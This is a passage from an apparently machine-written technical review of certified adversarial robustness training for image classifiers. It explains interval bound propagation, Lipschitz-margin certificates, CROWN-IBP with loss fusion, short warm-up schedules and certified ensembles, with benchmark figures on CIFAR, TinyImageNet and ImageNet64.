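# Scaling certified training to large models and datasets

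## Certified training and the ways of scaling it

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that, at a given input, one can prove that no change below a stated size will alter the prediction. Most of the work addresses a weakness in image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can make many of them assign an image to a different class. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the systematic study of these perturbations to two groups that described the problem independently in 2013 and 2014. Since 2018, two lines of research have tried to extend robustness proofs from small networks and thumbnail images towards the sizes common elsewhere in machine learning. One computes bounds on every activation in the network, and the other limits how sharply the network's output can respond to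 its input.

Proofs about small changes to an image require a way to measure the size of a change. An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change, or perturbation, is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation that a guarantee covers. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows an adversary to change every value by up to eight brightness levels. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 limits the combined change instead. In a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, the adversary can change one value by 36 levels or every value by about 0.65 of a level.

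Two scores recur below. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within radius ε changes the prediction. The definition requires a correct classification because a certificate by itself establishes only that the prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

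An image that the proof method cannot settle counts as a failure, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy. Accuracy under a strong attack is an upper bound. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports a network with 78.8% clean accuracy on small photographs, 67.7% under attack and 64.4% certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 64.4% and 67.7%.

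### Why adversarial training gives no proof

The best-known defence, adversarial training, alternates two steps. For each training image, an attack searches for the perturbation within radius ε that raises the loss most, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the permitted region, repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss, and clips the result back into the region after each step.

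PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. The loss on an attacked image is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and reducing this bound doesn't limit how high the worst-case loss can be. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network classifies a handwritten eight. After 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts at ε = 0.1, the network still classified the worst result as an eight, but exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same radius that it classified as a two.

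Mao and colleagues trained a network against PGD attacks on the same photographs at 2/255, then tried to prove its robustness. The network had 88.7% clean accuracy and 72.4% accuracy under a strong suite of attacks, both well above the certified network described earlier, but its certified accuracy was approximately zero. That figure is based on only ten test images, none of which the verifier settled within 1,000 seconds each. The failure to prove robustness does not show that the network is fragile.

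The obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that a network is robust at an input or finds a counterexample. This task is NP-complete for networks that use the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with network size. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they solve an easier, approximate problem, but they fail to prove robustness at some inputs where the network is robust.

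Robustness and provability are thus separate properties. Brau and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a linear classifier. An exact formula gives the distance to its decision boundary, so certification is trivial, but the distances may be tiny. Certified training aims for both properties and has two main deterministic approaches.

### Interval bound propagation

The first route, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries a lower and an upper bound for every activation through the network, layer by layer. Most layers are affine: they compute Wz + b from their input z, with a weight matrix W and a bias b. Suppose the inputs lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r. The output intervals then have

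centre μ′ = Wμ + b and radius r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The lower bound is μ′ − r′ and the upper bound μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one simply applies it to both ends: an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. For ℓ∞ perturbations the starting point is exact, since the permitted region is a box with the image at its centre and radius ε in every direction.

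Mao and colleagues give a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum has centre 0 and radius 2, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns this interval into [0, 2], and subtracting the result from 2 leaves y between 0 and 2. This proves that y is never negative for inputs in the given range.

In a classifier, the same arithmetic gives an interval for each class score. If the lower bound of the correct class is above the upper bound of every other class, the prediction is certified. To train on these bounds, Gowal and colleagues compute the ordinary classification loss on the worst scores the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and all others at their upper bounds. They combine this loss with the loss on the clean image. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so it is feasible to repeat at every training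 step.

Interval bounds are always valid, but they can be very loose. For example, if two hidden units both equal x, where x can vary by ε either side of its starting value, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0. The rule gives centre 0 and radius |1|ε + |−1|ε = 2ε, so the interval is [−2ε, 2ε]. Each unit's interval is correct on its own, but the calculation does not account for the two units moving together. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how such errors compound as each layer further widens the inflated intervals from the layer before it.

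Linear relaxation reduces the slack by bounding each nonlinearity above and below with linear functions of its input. One can then trace the output bounds back to the original input and let terms cancel, as x − x would exactly in the subtraction example. The method must still approximate unstable ReLUs, which may be on or off depending on the perturbation because their input interval contains zero. According to *Position* (2025), IBP applies more generally, while relaxation usually gives tighter bounds.

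Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained on interval bounds adapts until those bounds are fairly tight for it, whereas the early literature had expected tighter bounds to train better networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, interval arithmetic alone certified 31.6% of test images for their trained network, and an exact solver, which needs far more computation, raised this only to 32.0%. Eight years later, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still described IBP as the core of all recent leading methods, which is true of the ℓ∞ work. The adaptation lowers clean accuracy considerably, and much of the later research tries to recover that accuracy.

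### The Lipschitz margin certificate

The other route does without intervals. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and every perturbation δ.

Let F(x) be the list of class scores and let M be the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Under a perturbation δ the winning score changes by some amount a and the score of any chosen rival by some amount b, so the gap between them changes by a − b. Since the Lipschitz condition limits the length of the whole change in the scores, a² + b² can be at most L²‖δ‖². The worst split within that limit has the winner falling and the rival rising by the same amount, L‖δ‖/√2 each, and the gap then shrinks by √2·L‖δ‖. Every rival started at least M behind. The prediction therefore cannot change as long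 as

‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this bound and built a training method on it.

If a network has L = 1 and the top score for an image exceeds the runner-up by a margin of 0.4, the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. The image is therefore certified at the common test radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) but not at radius 1, another common choice, which would require a margin of about 1.41. The check uses only scores the network has already computed, so certifying a prediction takes one forward pass.

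The difficulty is finding L. For a single affine layer, L is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU has constant 1. Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed, so the product over all layers is a valid bound for the network, but it is often much too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared this bound with the steepest slope they could find in a small network. The bound was 40 times larger than that slope after ordinary training and 1.4 times larger after training for the certificate. The subtraction example shows why the product can overestimate. Copying x into two units stretches distances by √2 and subtracting two units can stretch them by another √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 0.

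Most researchers in this line therefore fix the Lipschitz constant L by design. If no layer stretches distances, neither does the network, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Orthogonal weight matrices suit this design because they preserve the length of every vector and keep the product bound tight. Training then has to produce large margins, and it cannot do so by scaling up the scores, because multiplying them all by ten would also multiply L by ten. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins yields certificates that are correct but close to zero. Lipschitz bounds also exist for other norms, but De Palma notes that they are most effective for ℓ2.

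Randomized smoothing was scaled to full-size ImageNet early. It classifies many copies of an input with random noise added, takes the majority vote, and derives a certified radius from how large the majority is. Its guarantee is probabilistic, and each input needs many forward passes. Interval and Lipschitz bounds give deterministic guarantees and need only one or two passes.

### Datasets and customary radii

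Nearly all results on larger problems use five image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and its images are twice as wide and tall. ImageNet64, also called downscaled ImageNet, has all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, while full ImageNet keeps them at the resolution usual for ordinary classifiers. The ℓ∞ radii below come from Mao and colleagues and, for ImageNet64, from Gowal and colleagues. The ℓ2 radii come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which takes its ImageNet radius of 1 from the literature on randomized smoothing. A dash means that there is no established radius for that dataset and norm.

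| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | ℓ∞ radii | ℓ2 radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 10 | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 100 | – | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 12,288 | 200 | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| ImageNet64 | 64×64 | 12,288 | 1,000 | 1/255 | – |
| ImageNet | 224×224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | – | 36/255, 1 |

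Certified accuracies at different radii are not directly comparable. A single trained CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues scores 73.2% at 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. Scores in different norms are not directly comparable either, even when the radii look similar. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median ℓ2 radius of 1.02. This guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036, because an ℓ∞ adversary may change all 784 values by the full radius at once. An earlier method had guaranteed an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for over 94% of images. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledged that their method was weaker than the earlier one in ℓ∞ but stronger in ℓ2.

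Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. For the CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, interval bounds alone gave 44.1% certified accuracy and the exact solver gave 50.0%. Mao and colleagues complain that papers routinely quote competing methods' results obtained with different verifiers and time limits, so a gain of a point or two between papers may have nothing to do with training.

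### What there is to scale

Scaling can mean enlarging the training data, the image resolution, the number of classes or the network itself, through more layers, wider layers or more parameters. In ordinary deep learning, a larger network reliably improves accuracy, but in certified training each extra layer can also loosen the bound. Certified networks have stayed small by current standards. Hu and colleagues write that most Lipschitz systems before theirs had at most 32 million parameters, although their own comparison includes several with 83 million or more.

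More data can mean more real photographs or images sampled from a generative model. How much is needed depends on the size of the network. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their networks on the CIFAR datasets, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, which they attributed to overfitting on too few images. Higher resolution gives the network more detail, but it also gives the adversary more values to change and alters what a fixed radius means.

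Each added class is one more alternative that the proof has to rule out, and the margin depends only on the closest one. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 nearly isolates this effect, since they have the same image size and total number of images, though CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many per class. A 256-million-parameter model by Hu and colleagues reaches 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.4% and 44.1% on CIFAR-100. Most of the drop in certified accuracy reflects lower clean accuracy, but the certified share of correct answers also falls, from 86% to 77%.

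Other steps up the table are harder to interpret. Going from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet changes the resolution, the classes and the data all at once. ImageNet64 and full ImageNet have the same classes and differ in resolution, but the main deterministic results on ImageNet64 are for ℓ∞ perturbations and use interval bounds, while those on full ImageNet are for ℓ2 perturbations and use Lipschitz networks.

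## 2018–2021: first certified networks on reduced-size ImageNet, and what bound-based losses cost

In early 2018, researchers could train only small networks to be provably robust. The method that had scaled furthest, published by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in 2017, used linear relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trained the network to lower it. The computation it required grew, in the worst case, with the square of the number of hidden units. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such methods could extend to larger networks, and aimed to remove the quadratic term.

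### Random projections

For any quantity q inside the network, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of the form

q ≥ a·x + d − ε‖a‖₁.

Here x is the clean image, the vector a has one coefficient for each input value, and d collects the biases and the slack from unstable ReLUs. The last term accounts for the perturbation. An ℓ∞ adversary moves every input value by ε in whichever direction lowers q, so the total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is the ℓ1 norm ‖a‖₁.

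The method takes so much computation because it needs this norm for every hidden unit. Relaxing a ReLU requires knowing the range of its input, so the method has to bound all the hidden units before it can bound the output, and each unit has its own vector a. Forming these vectors explicitly requires sending a separate example through the relaxed network for every input value and every unstable ReLU. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a mid-sized network has tens of thousands of hidden units. Each pass also takes longer in a larger network, which is why the computation grows quadratically.

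Wong and colleagues estimate the norm with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If each entry of a is multiplied by an independent Cauchy draw and the results are added, the total also follows a Cauchy distribution, and the median of its absolute value is ‖a‖₁. For a = (3, −4), that median is 7. The relaxed network is linear, so pushing a vector of random draws through it gives a random total for every unit at once, and a never has to be written out. Repeating this with a fixed number of random vectors and taking the median of the absolute values gives the estimate. The slack terms in d need a similar projection. Wong and colleagues used 50 random vectors in most experiments, and the amount of computation now grew linearly with the size of the network.

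Because the training loss uses an estimate of the bound, it can understate the worst case. The certificates remain valid because Wong and colleagues compute the exact bound at test time, when they no longer have to store gradients. The loss of accuracy was small where they could measure it. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their small network reached 95.5% certified accuracy with exact training and 95.0% with projections. Ten random vectors gave comparable results, and each epoch took under a minute and used less than 700 MB of memory on one graphics card. Exact training of the same architecture had taken hours and gigabytes of memory.

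On CIFAR-10 they trained networks of three sizes. The largest had residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. The table lists clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, both as percentages.

| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Seconds per epoch | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 0.2 million | 48 | 61.1 / 47.3 | 27.8 / 20.8 |
| Large | 62,464 | 2.5 million | 466 | 68.7 / 53.4 | 19.4 / 16.6 |
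| Residual | 107,496 | 4.2 million | 1,685 | 68.3 / 53.9 | 28.7 / 21.8 |

The best earlier certified accuracy at 2/255 was 20%, so even the small network was a large advance. Larger networks brought little further gain, however. The residual network took 3.6 times as long per epoch as the large one and gained half a point at 2/255. At 8/255 the large network did worse than the small one. Wong and colleagues explain that the robustness term acts as a strong regulariser and drives many filters and weights to exactly zero, which leaves much of the network's capacity unused. They used cascades of several networks to reduce the error. They describe their networks as more than ten times larger than any considered in earlier work on certified robustness. In a footnote, they acknowledge the irony that a paper about scaling stops at CIFAR-10.

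### Interval bounds reach 1,000 classes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) doesn't need random projections, because it computes each unit's interval from the intervals in the layer before it, without tracing anything back to the input. Gowal and colleagues compared training times on a small MNIST network. An epoch took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven attack steps, and two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues using 50 random vectors. They couldn't scale that last method beyond the 2.5-million-parameter network that Wong and colleagues call large.

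Gowal and colleagues used the savings to train a WideResNet-10-10, a residual network with widened layers, on ImageNet64. It had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, 17 times as many hidden units as the residual network of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues compared three ways of training at a perturbation radius of 1/255 and tested on 10,000 validation images.

| Training on ImageNet64 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
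|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Adversarial | 48.5% | 30.0% | – |
| IBP | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The 6.1% is well above the 0.1% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer, and Gowal and colleagues believed it was the first non-trivial robustness proof on any version of ImageNet. But the IBP network classified only a third as many clean images correctly as the adversarially trained one. Its accuracy under attack was also lower, at 9.1% against 30.0%, so adversarial training was the better choice for anyone who only needed to resist known attacks.

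Gowal and colleagues certified the network with interval bounds because an exact solver was too slow at this size. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the exact solver had added about six points to the interval result, so some of this network's three-point gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may come from loose interval bounds.

Because the radius was small, intervals may not have been the best choice for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, IBP reached 32.0% certified accuracy at radius 8/255, against 21.8% for the best single network of Wong and colleagues, but at 2/255 it reached 50.0% against their 53.9%. Gowal and colleagues also observed that the relaxation method was more effective at small radii. Researchers therefore had a reason to try linear relaxation on 64-pixel images, if they could reduce its computational demands enough.

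### The factor of K in CROWN-IBP

Gowal and colleagues suggested using tighter but slower relaxations alongside IBP early in training, when the intervals in deep and wide networks are loosest. Huan Zhang and colleagues published one such method, CROWN-IBP, in 2020. Xu, Shi and colleagues explain how CROWN-IBP combines the two bounds and analyse how much computation it needs in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020).

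If an ordinary forward pass takes time T, IBP takes about 2T. A backward linear bound starts from an output and replaces each layer with a linear function of the layer before it, until only the input remains. For a single output, this resembles backpropagation, with one coefficient for each neuron, and takes time proportional to T. A classifier with K classes has K margins to bound, one against each class, so every neuron needs K coefficients and the time rises to about KT.

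The hidden units still need bounds of their own, since these determine how to relax the ReLUs. Computing them with the same backward method takes about NT, where N is the number of hidden units. For the WideResNet of Gowal and colleagues, that would mean a factor of 1.8 million. Running the linear bounds forwards instead would require a coefficient for every input value at every neuron, which is 12,288 coefficients per neuron for a 64×64 colour image.

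CROWN-IBP gets the hidden-unit bounds from intervals and reserves the backward pass for the output. Each training step has three stages:

1. An interval pass gives every hidden unit a lower and an upper bound, in time 2T.
2. These bounds fix the two lines that enclose each unstable ReLU.
3. A backward pass traces the K margins through those lines to the input, in time KT.

Xu and colleagues work through a small network by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output. Interval bounds alone place the output between −56 and 32. The last stage, the backward pass, narrows this range to between −42 and 24.3, because terms that depend on the same input partly cancel.

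The training loss uses a weighted average of the linear-relaxation and interval bounds on the network's output. The weight on the linear bound falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation radius grows, so the final epochs train on interval bounds alone. Linear relaxation guides early training, but the finished network has adapted to interval bounds and can be verified using only those bounds.

The factor K is tolerable for ten classes, but it is 200 on TinyImageNet and 1,000 on ImageNet64. The coefficients also require memory as well as computation time.

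### Loss fusion

Xu and colleagues removed the factor with a technique they call loss fusion. Training needs only one number for each image, the loss, and the K margins are intermediate steps towards it. Let mᵢ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. The standard cross-entropy loss is then

L = log S, where S = exp(−m₁) + … + exp(−m_K).

CROWN-IBP finds a lower bound for each margin separately and substitutes all K of them into this formula. Loss fusion treats S itself as the output of the network. It first uses IBP to find an interval containing each margin, which takes little computation. Over that interval, the straight line joining the two ends of the exponential curve lies above the curve, so it is an upper bound. Adding the K lines gives a single linear function of the margins, which the method traces back to the input in time proportional to T, regardless of the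 number of classes. Because the logarithm is increasing, the log of the upper bound on S is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The straight line can also make the bound tighter. Using a separate worst case for every margin replaces the exponential with its highest value on the interval. If the exponent ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, that value is 4.48 everywhere, whereas the line has fallen to 2.35 by the middle of the interval. The line also preserves each term's dependence on the input, so a perturbation that raises one term and lowers another doesn't count as the worst case for both. Xu and colleagues prove that fusion is at least as tight when both methods start from the same margin bounds. They add that the margin bounds generally differ in practice, because fusion takes them from IBP while CROWN-IBP computes tighter ones by the backward pass.

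Fusion speeds up training but not certification, where a bound on the sum is a cruder test than separate bounds on each margin. Xu and colleagues verified all their image classifiers with ordinary interval bounds.

Their other contribution was a software library, auto_LiRPA, which derives linear bounds for a PyTorch model automatically. Researchers had previously derived and programmed the bounds by hand for each architecture, so most certified networks were simple chains of layers. The library treats a network as a graph of operations and works backwards from the output, processing each operation only after all those that depend on it, much as automatic differentiation does for gradients. This allowed Xu and colleagues to train a WideResNet, the seven-layer convolutional network CNN7 with batch normalization, a DenseNet, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and a ResNeXt,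 which splits its computation into parallel groups.

### Measured time and memory

Xu and colleagues measured each method's seconds per epoch and memory use on four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total. The table gives their results on TinyImageNet with batches of 100 images. It omits linear relaxation without loss fusion, which ran out of memory on all four networks.

| Network | Standard training | IBP | Relaxation with loss fusion |
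|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | 163 s, 10.6 GB |
| DenseNet | 135 s, 8.6 GB | 319 s, 20.6 GB | 514 s, 34.8 GB |
| WideResNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | 636 s, 39.1 GB |
| ResNeXt | 93 s, 4.3 GB | 191 s, 7.1 GB | 338 s, 11.7 GB |

IBP took two to three times as long as standard training, as expected from the number of passes. Relaxation with fusion took three to five times as long as standard training, or 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as IBP. Fusion matters less with ten classes. On CIFAR-10, an epoch for CNN7 took 12 seconds with standard training, 56 seconds with relaxation alone, and 33 seconds with relaxation and fusion. Even on CIFAR-10, the DenseNet and the WideResNet ran out of memory without fusion at a batch size of 256.

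On TinyImageNet, CNN7 without fusion fitted on the four cards only in batches of 12, and an epoch took 4,344 seconds. With fusion, it fitted in batches of 600 and an epoch took 98 seconds. For ResNeXt, fusion cut the time from 5,581 to 119 seconds. These speed-ups of 44 and 47 times are substantial but short of the two orders of magnitude that Xu and colleagues claim in their introduction. The DenseNet and the WideResNet did not fit without fusion even with one image on each card, so no speed-up can be calculated for them.

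By then, memory was a tighter limit than time. The TinyImageNet WideResNet used 39 of the 44 GB with batches of 100, and Xu and colleagues had to train it in batches of 110 instead of the 120 they used for the other networks. For ImageNet64 they tried only a WideResNet, also in batches of 110. Gowal and colleagues had trained theirs in batches of 1,024 on 32 Google TPU cores.

### What the tighter bounds gained

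Xu and colleagues trained every network twice on TinyImageNet at 1/255 with the same settings, once with IBP alone and once with relaxation and loss fusion. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | IBP | Relaxation with loss fusion | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 21.5% / 12.0% | 21.6% / 12.7% | 0.7 points |
| DenseNet | 21.6% / 13.1% | 22.0% / 14.6% | 1.4 points |
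| WideResNet | 26.5% / 14.9% | 27.8% / 15.9% | 1.0 point |
| ResNeXt | 21.1% / 12.3% | 21.4% / 13.1% | 0.8 points |

Relaxation helped in every case, but only slightly. The choice of network mattered more, with the WideResNet three points ahead of CNN7. Accuracy under attack differed by less than half a point between the two training methods in each case. For the DenseNet, it fell by 0.2 points while certified accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The gain on TinyImageNet therefore seems to come mostly from being able to prove more of the network's robustness with intervals.

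On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the gains were larger, between 2.0 and 2.9 points, and the networks ranked differently. CNN7 came first with 33.4% certified accuracy, ahead of the DenseNet at 32.4%, the WideResNet at 32.2% and the ResNeXt at 31.8%. The more complicated architectures therefore brought no benefit on this smaller dataset. The WideResNet's layers were 2.5 times as wide on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which may account for some of its lead there.

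The ImageNet64 WideResNet reached 16.2% clean accuracy, 10.3% under PGD and 8.7% certified accuracy at 1/255. Its certified accuracy was 2.6 points higher than Gowal and colleagues had obtained, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy halved, from 3.0 to 1.5 points. It is unclear how much of this is due to linear relaxation, because Xu and colleagues report no IBP run of their own on ImageNet64, and their network had a different training schedule, batch size and hardware from the earlier one. In the controlled comparisons on TinyImageNet, at the same radius, relaxation added at most 1.4 points.

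### Why training starts with a small radius

With all these methods, a network trained at the full radius from the first step usually learns nothing, so training has to increase the radius gradually, a requirement that a count of passes per step leaves out. The network's initial intervals are so wide that the worst-case scores contain almost no information about the image, and the easiest way to lower the loss is to make the output independent of the input. When Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 without a gradual increase, every model failed to train and the best accuracy was 11.35%, about what a model gets by predicting the same digit every time.

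The standard remedy is to train the network first on the ordinary loss, then increase the radius in small steps from zero to its target. Gowal and colleagues also shift weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss as the radius grows. Xu and colleagues increase the radius exponentially at first and linearly later, to avoid a sudden jump early on, and stop at 10% above the test radius.

These schedules take up much of the training. On ImageNet64, Gowal and colleagues trained for 160 epochs, using the ordinary loss for the first 8 and raising the radius over the next 80. Xu and colleagues trained for 240 epochs on the same dataset, with 100 on the ordinary loss, 80 raising the radius and the last 60 at full radius. Their TinyImageNet schedule had 800 epochs, with the radius rising over 400 of them. Those 400 epochs would take 67 hours on four GPUs at the speed they measured for the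 WideResNet with its largest batch, about 605 seconds per epoch.

CIFAR-10 schedules were even longer, at 3,200 epochs for Gowal and colleagues and 2,000 for Xu and colleagues. When Gowal and colleagues trained for only 350 epochs with smaller batches, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 32% to 28.3%. Xu and colleagues note that other groups couldn't easily reproduce the 31.6% certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues reported with IBP, and they cite a later attempt that reached 29.2%. Their own four IBP networks scored between 29.6% and 30.4%.

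### Short warm-up

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, asked why a long warm-up was necessary. They argue that it is partly a compute-intensive search for good initial weights. One cause they identify is that intervals widen from layer to layer in an untrained network with standard initial weights. They correct this by rescaling those weights.

The other cause is that training on interval bounds favours switching ReLUs off. A unit whose upper bound is zero or below outputs exactly zero under every allowed perturbation, so it adds no width to the intervals in later layers. But a unit that is off for an image contributes nothing to its classification and passes no gradient back, and a network with too many inactive units loses capacity. Shi and colleagues found that the imbalance between active and inactive units grew worse as they shortened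 the warm-up.

Shi and colleagues add batch normalization after every affine layer, whereas earlier certified networks had used it in some layers or not at all. Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs to a stable mean and variance. Here it also moves the centre of the bounds to zero, so fewer units end up permanently off. During the warm-up, they also add penalty terms that discourage the intervals from widening and keep active and inactive units in balance.

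With these changes, Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy was 35.0% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 17.6% at 1/255 on TinyImageNet, compared with 33.4% and 15.9% for the best networks of Xu and colleagues. They report that total training time was 20 to 60 times shorter than for earlier methods on the same convolutional architecture. Compared with the schedules of Xu and colleagues, using fewer epochs accounts for a factor of 12.5 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on TinyImageNet. Much of the rest presumably comes from faster epochs, since Shi and colleagues train on intervals without linear relaxation.

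CROWN-IBP and its fused version use linear bounds only while the radius is rising and finish on intervals, so any gain from the linear bounds must come from leading the network to a better starting point for the final phase. Shi and colleagues reached higher certified accuracy by improving the starting point directly. Their result shows that neither a long warm-up nor a backward pass was necessary for the accuracies of 2020. Linear relaxation may still have had some benefit, since batch normalization in every layer could have helped the older methods too. At the speed Xu and colleagues measured for CNN7 with plain IBP, 80 epochs on TinyImageNet take about two and a half hours on four GPUs, not counting the new penalty terms. With relaxation and loss fusion, the 400 epochs of rising radius in the older schedule took about 18 hours.

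## 2018–2023: ensembles, cascades and selector networks

Enlarging a single certified network brought little gain in these years, so several groups tried combining small ones. Each small network fits on modest hardware and trains separately, and networks that certify different images might together cover more of the test set than any one of them. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the possible gain with three hypothetical networks that each certify 50 of 100 images. If each of the first 75 images is certified by two of the three networks, a majority vote certifies all 75.

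A certificate for one network does not certify a combined prediction that may depend on several. The method of combining the networks determines what else must be proved. One can average their scores, try them in turn until one certifies the input, or train another network to choose between them.

### Averaging the scores

Suppose an ensemble scores each class by a weighted average of its members' scores, with weights αₜ that sum to 1. The correct class's margin over a given rival is then the same weighted average of the members' margins. If member t's margin stays above Mₜ under every perturbation within the radius, the ensemble's margin stays above Σ αₜMₜ. The prediction is certified if this sum is positive for every rival, so a member with a large margin can make up for one that can't certify the prediction alone.

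Linear relaxation gives a better test. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, bound each member's margin from below by a linear function of the perturbation δ, namely cₜ + aₜ·δ. As in the method of Wong and colleagues, the lowest value within the ℓ∞ radius is Mₜ = cₜ − ε‖aₜ‖₁. But the adversary has to use the same δ against every member. Averaging the linear functions first, and only then looking for the worst δ, gives the bound

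Σ αₜcₜ − ε‖Σ αₜaₜ‖₁.

This is never lower than Σ αₜMₜ, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and two equally weighted members both have c = 0.35, with a₁ = (3, 1) and a₂ = (1, −3). Each member's bound is 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05, so neither certifies the image. The averaged coefficients are (2, −1), so the ensemble's bound is 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, and the ensemble certifies the image. If both members had the coefficients (3, 1), the ensemble's bound would still be −0.05. Networks that respond to the same pixels in the same way fail on the same images, and averaging them doesn't improve the bound.

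Zhang and colleagues' method, RobBoost, chooses the weights by maximising these bounds on the training set. They applied it to 11 small CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, trained with the method of Wong and colleagues. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the ensemble certified 48.3% of test images with equal weights and 50.5% with optimised weights. At 8/255, it certified 25.5% and 25.7%. The best single network of Wong and colleagues, four times the size of all 11 together, had certified more at 2/255 (53.9%) but less at 8/255 (21.8%).

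Zhang and colleagues also trained five networks with the same architecture, giving each a random 80% of the pixels. At 2/255, the best single network reached 45.3% certified accuracy, and averaging the outputs of all five reached 46.4%. Optimising the weights in that average added nothing. In a third experiment, they trained networks in sequence, each to correct the failures of the existing ensemble. With up to five networks, certified accuracy rose from 60.2% to 65.4% on MNIST at radius 0.3, but only from 48.8% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Most of the gain usually came from the first two or three networks.

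### Making the members different

In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) deliberately made the networks differ by training each one to resist attacks only on images of certain digits. A network specialised in even digits certified 77.5% of those digits but 38.0% of all MNIST images at ε = 0.1. Averaging the specialised networks' scores certified up to 78.1% of images with two networks, 85.3% with five and 85.6% with ten, compared with 72.7% for one network trained on all digits.

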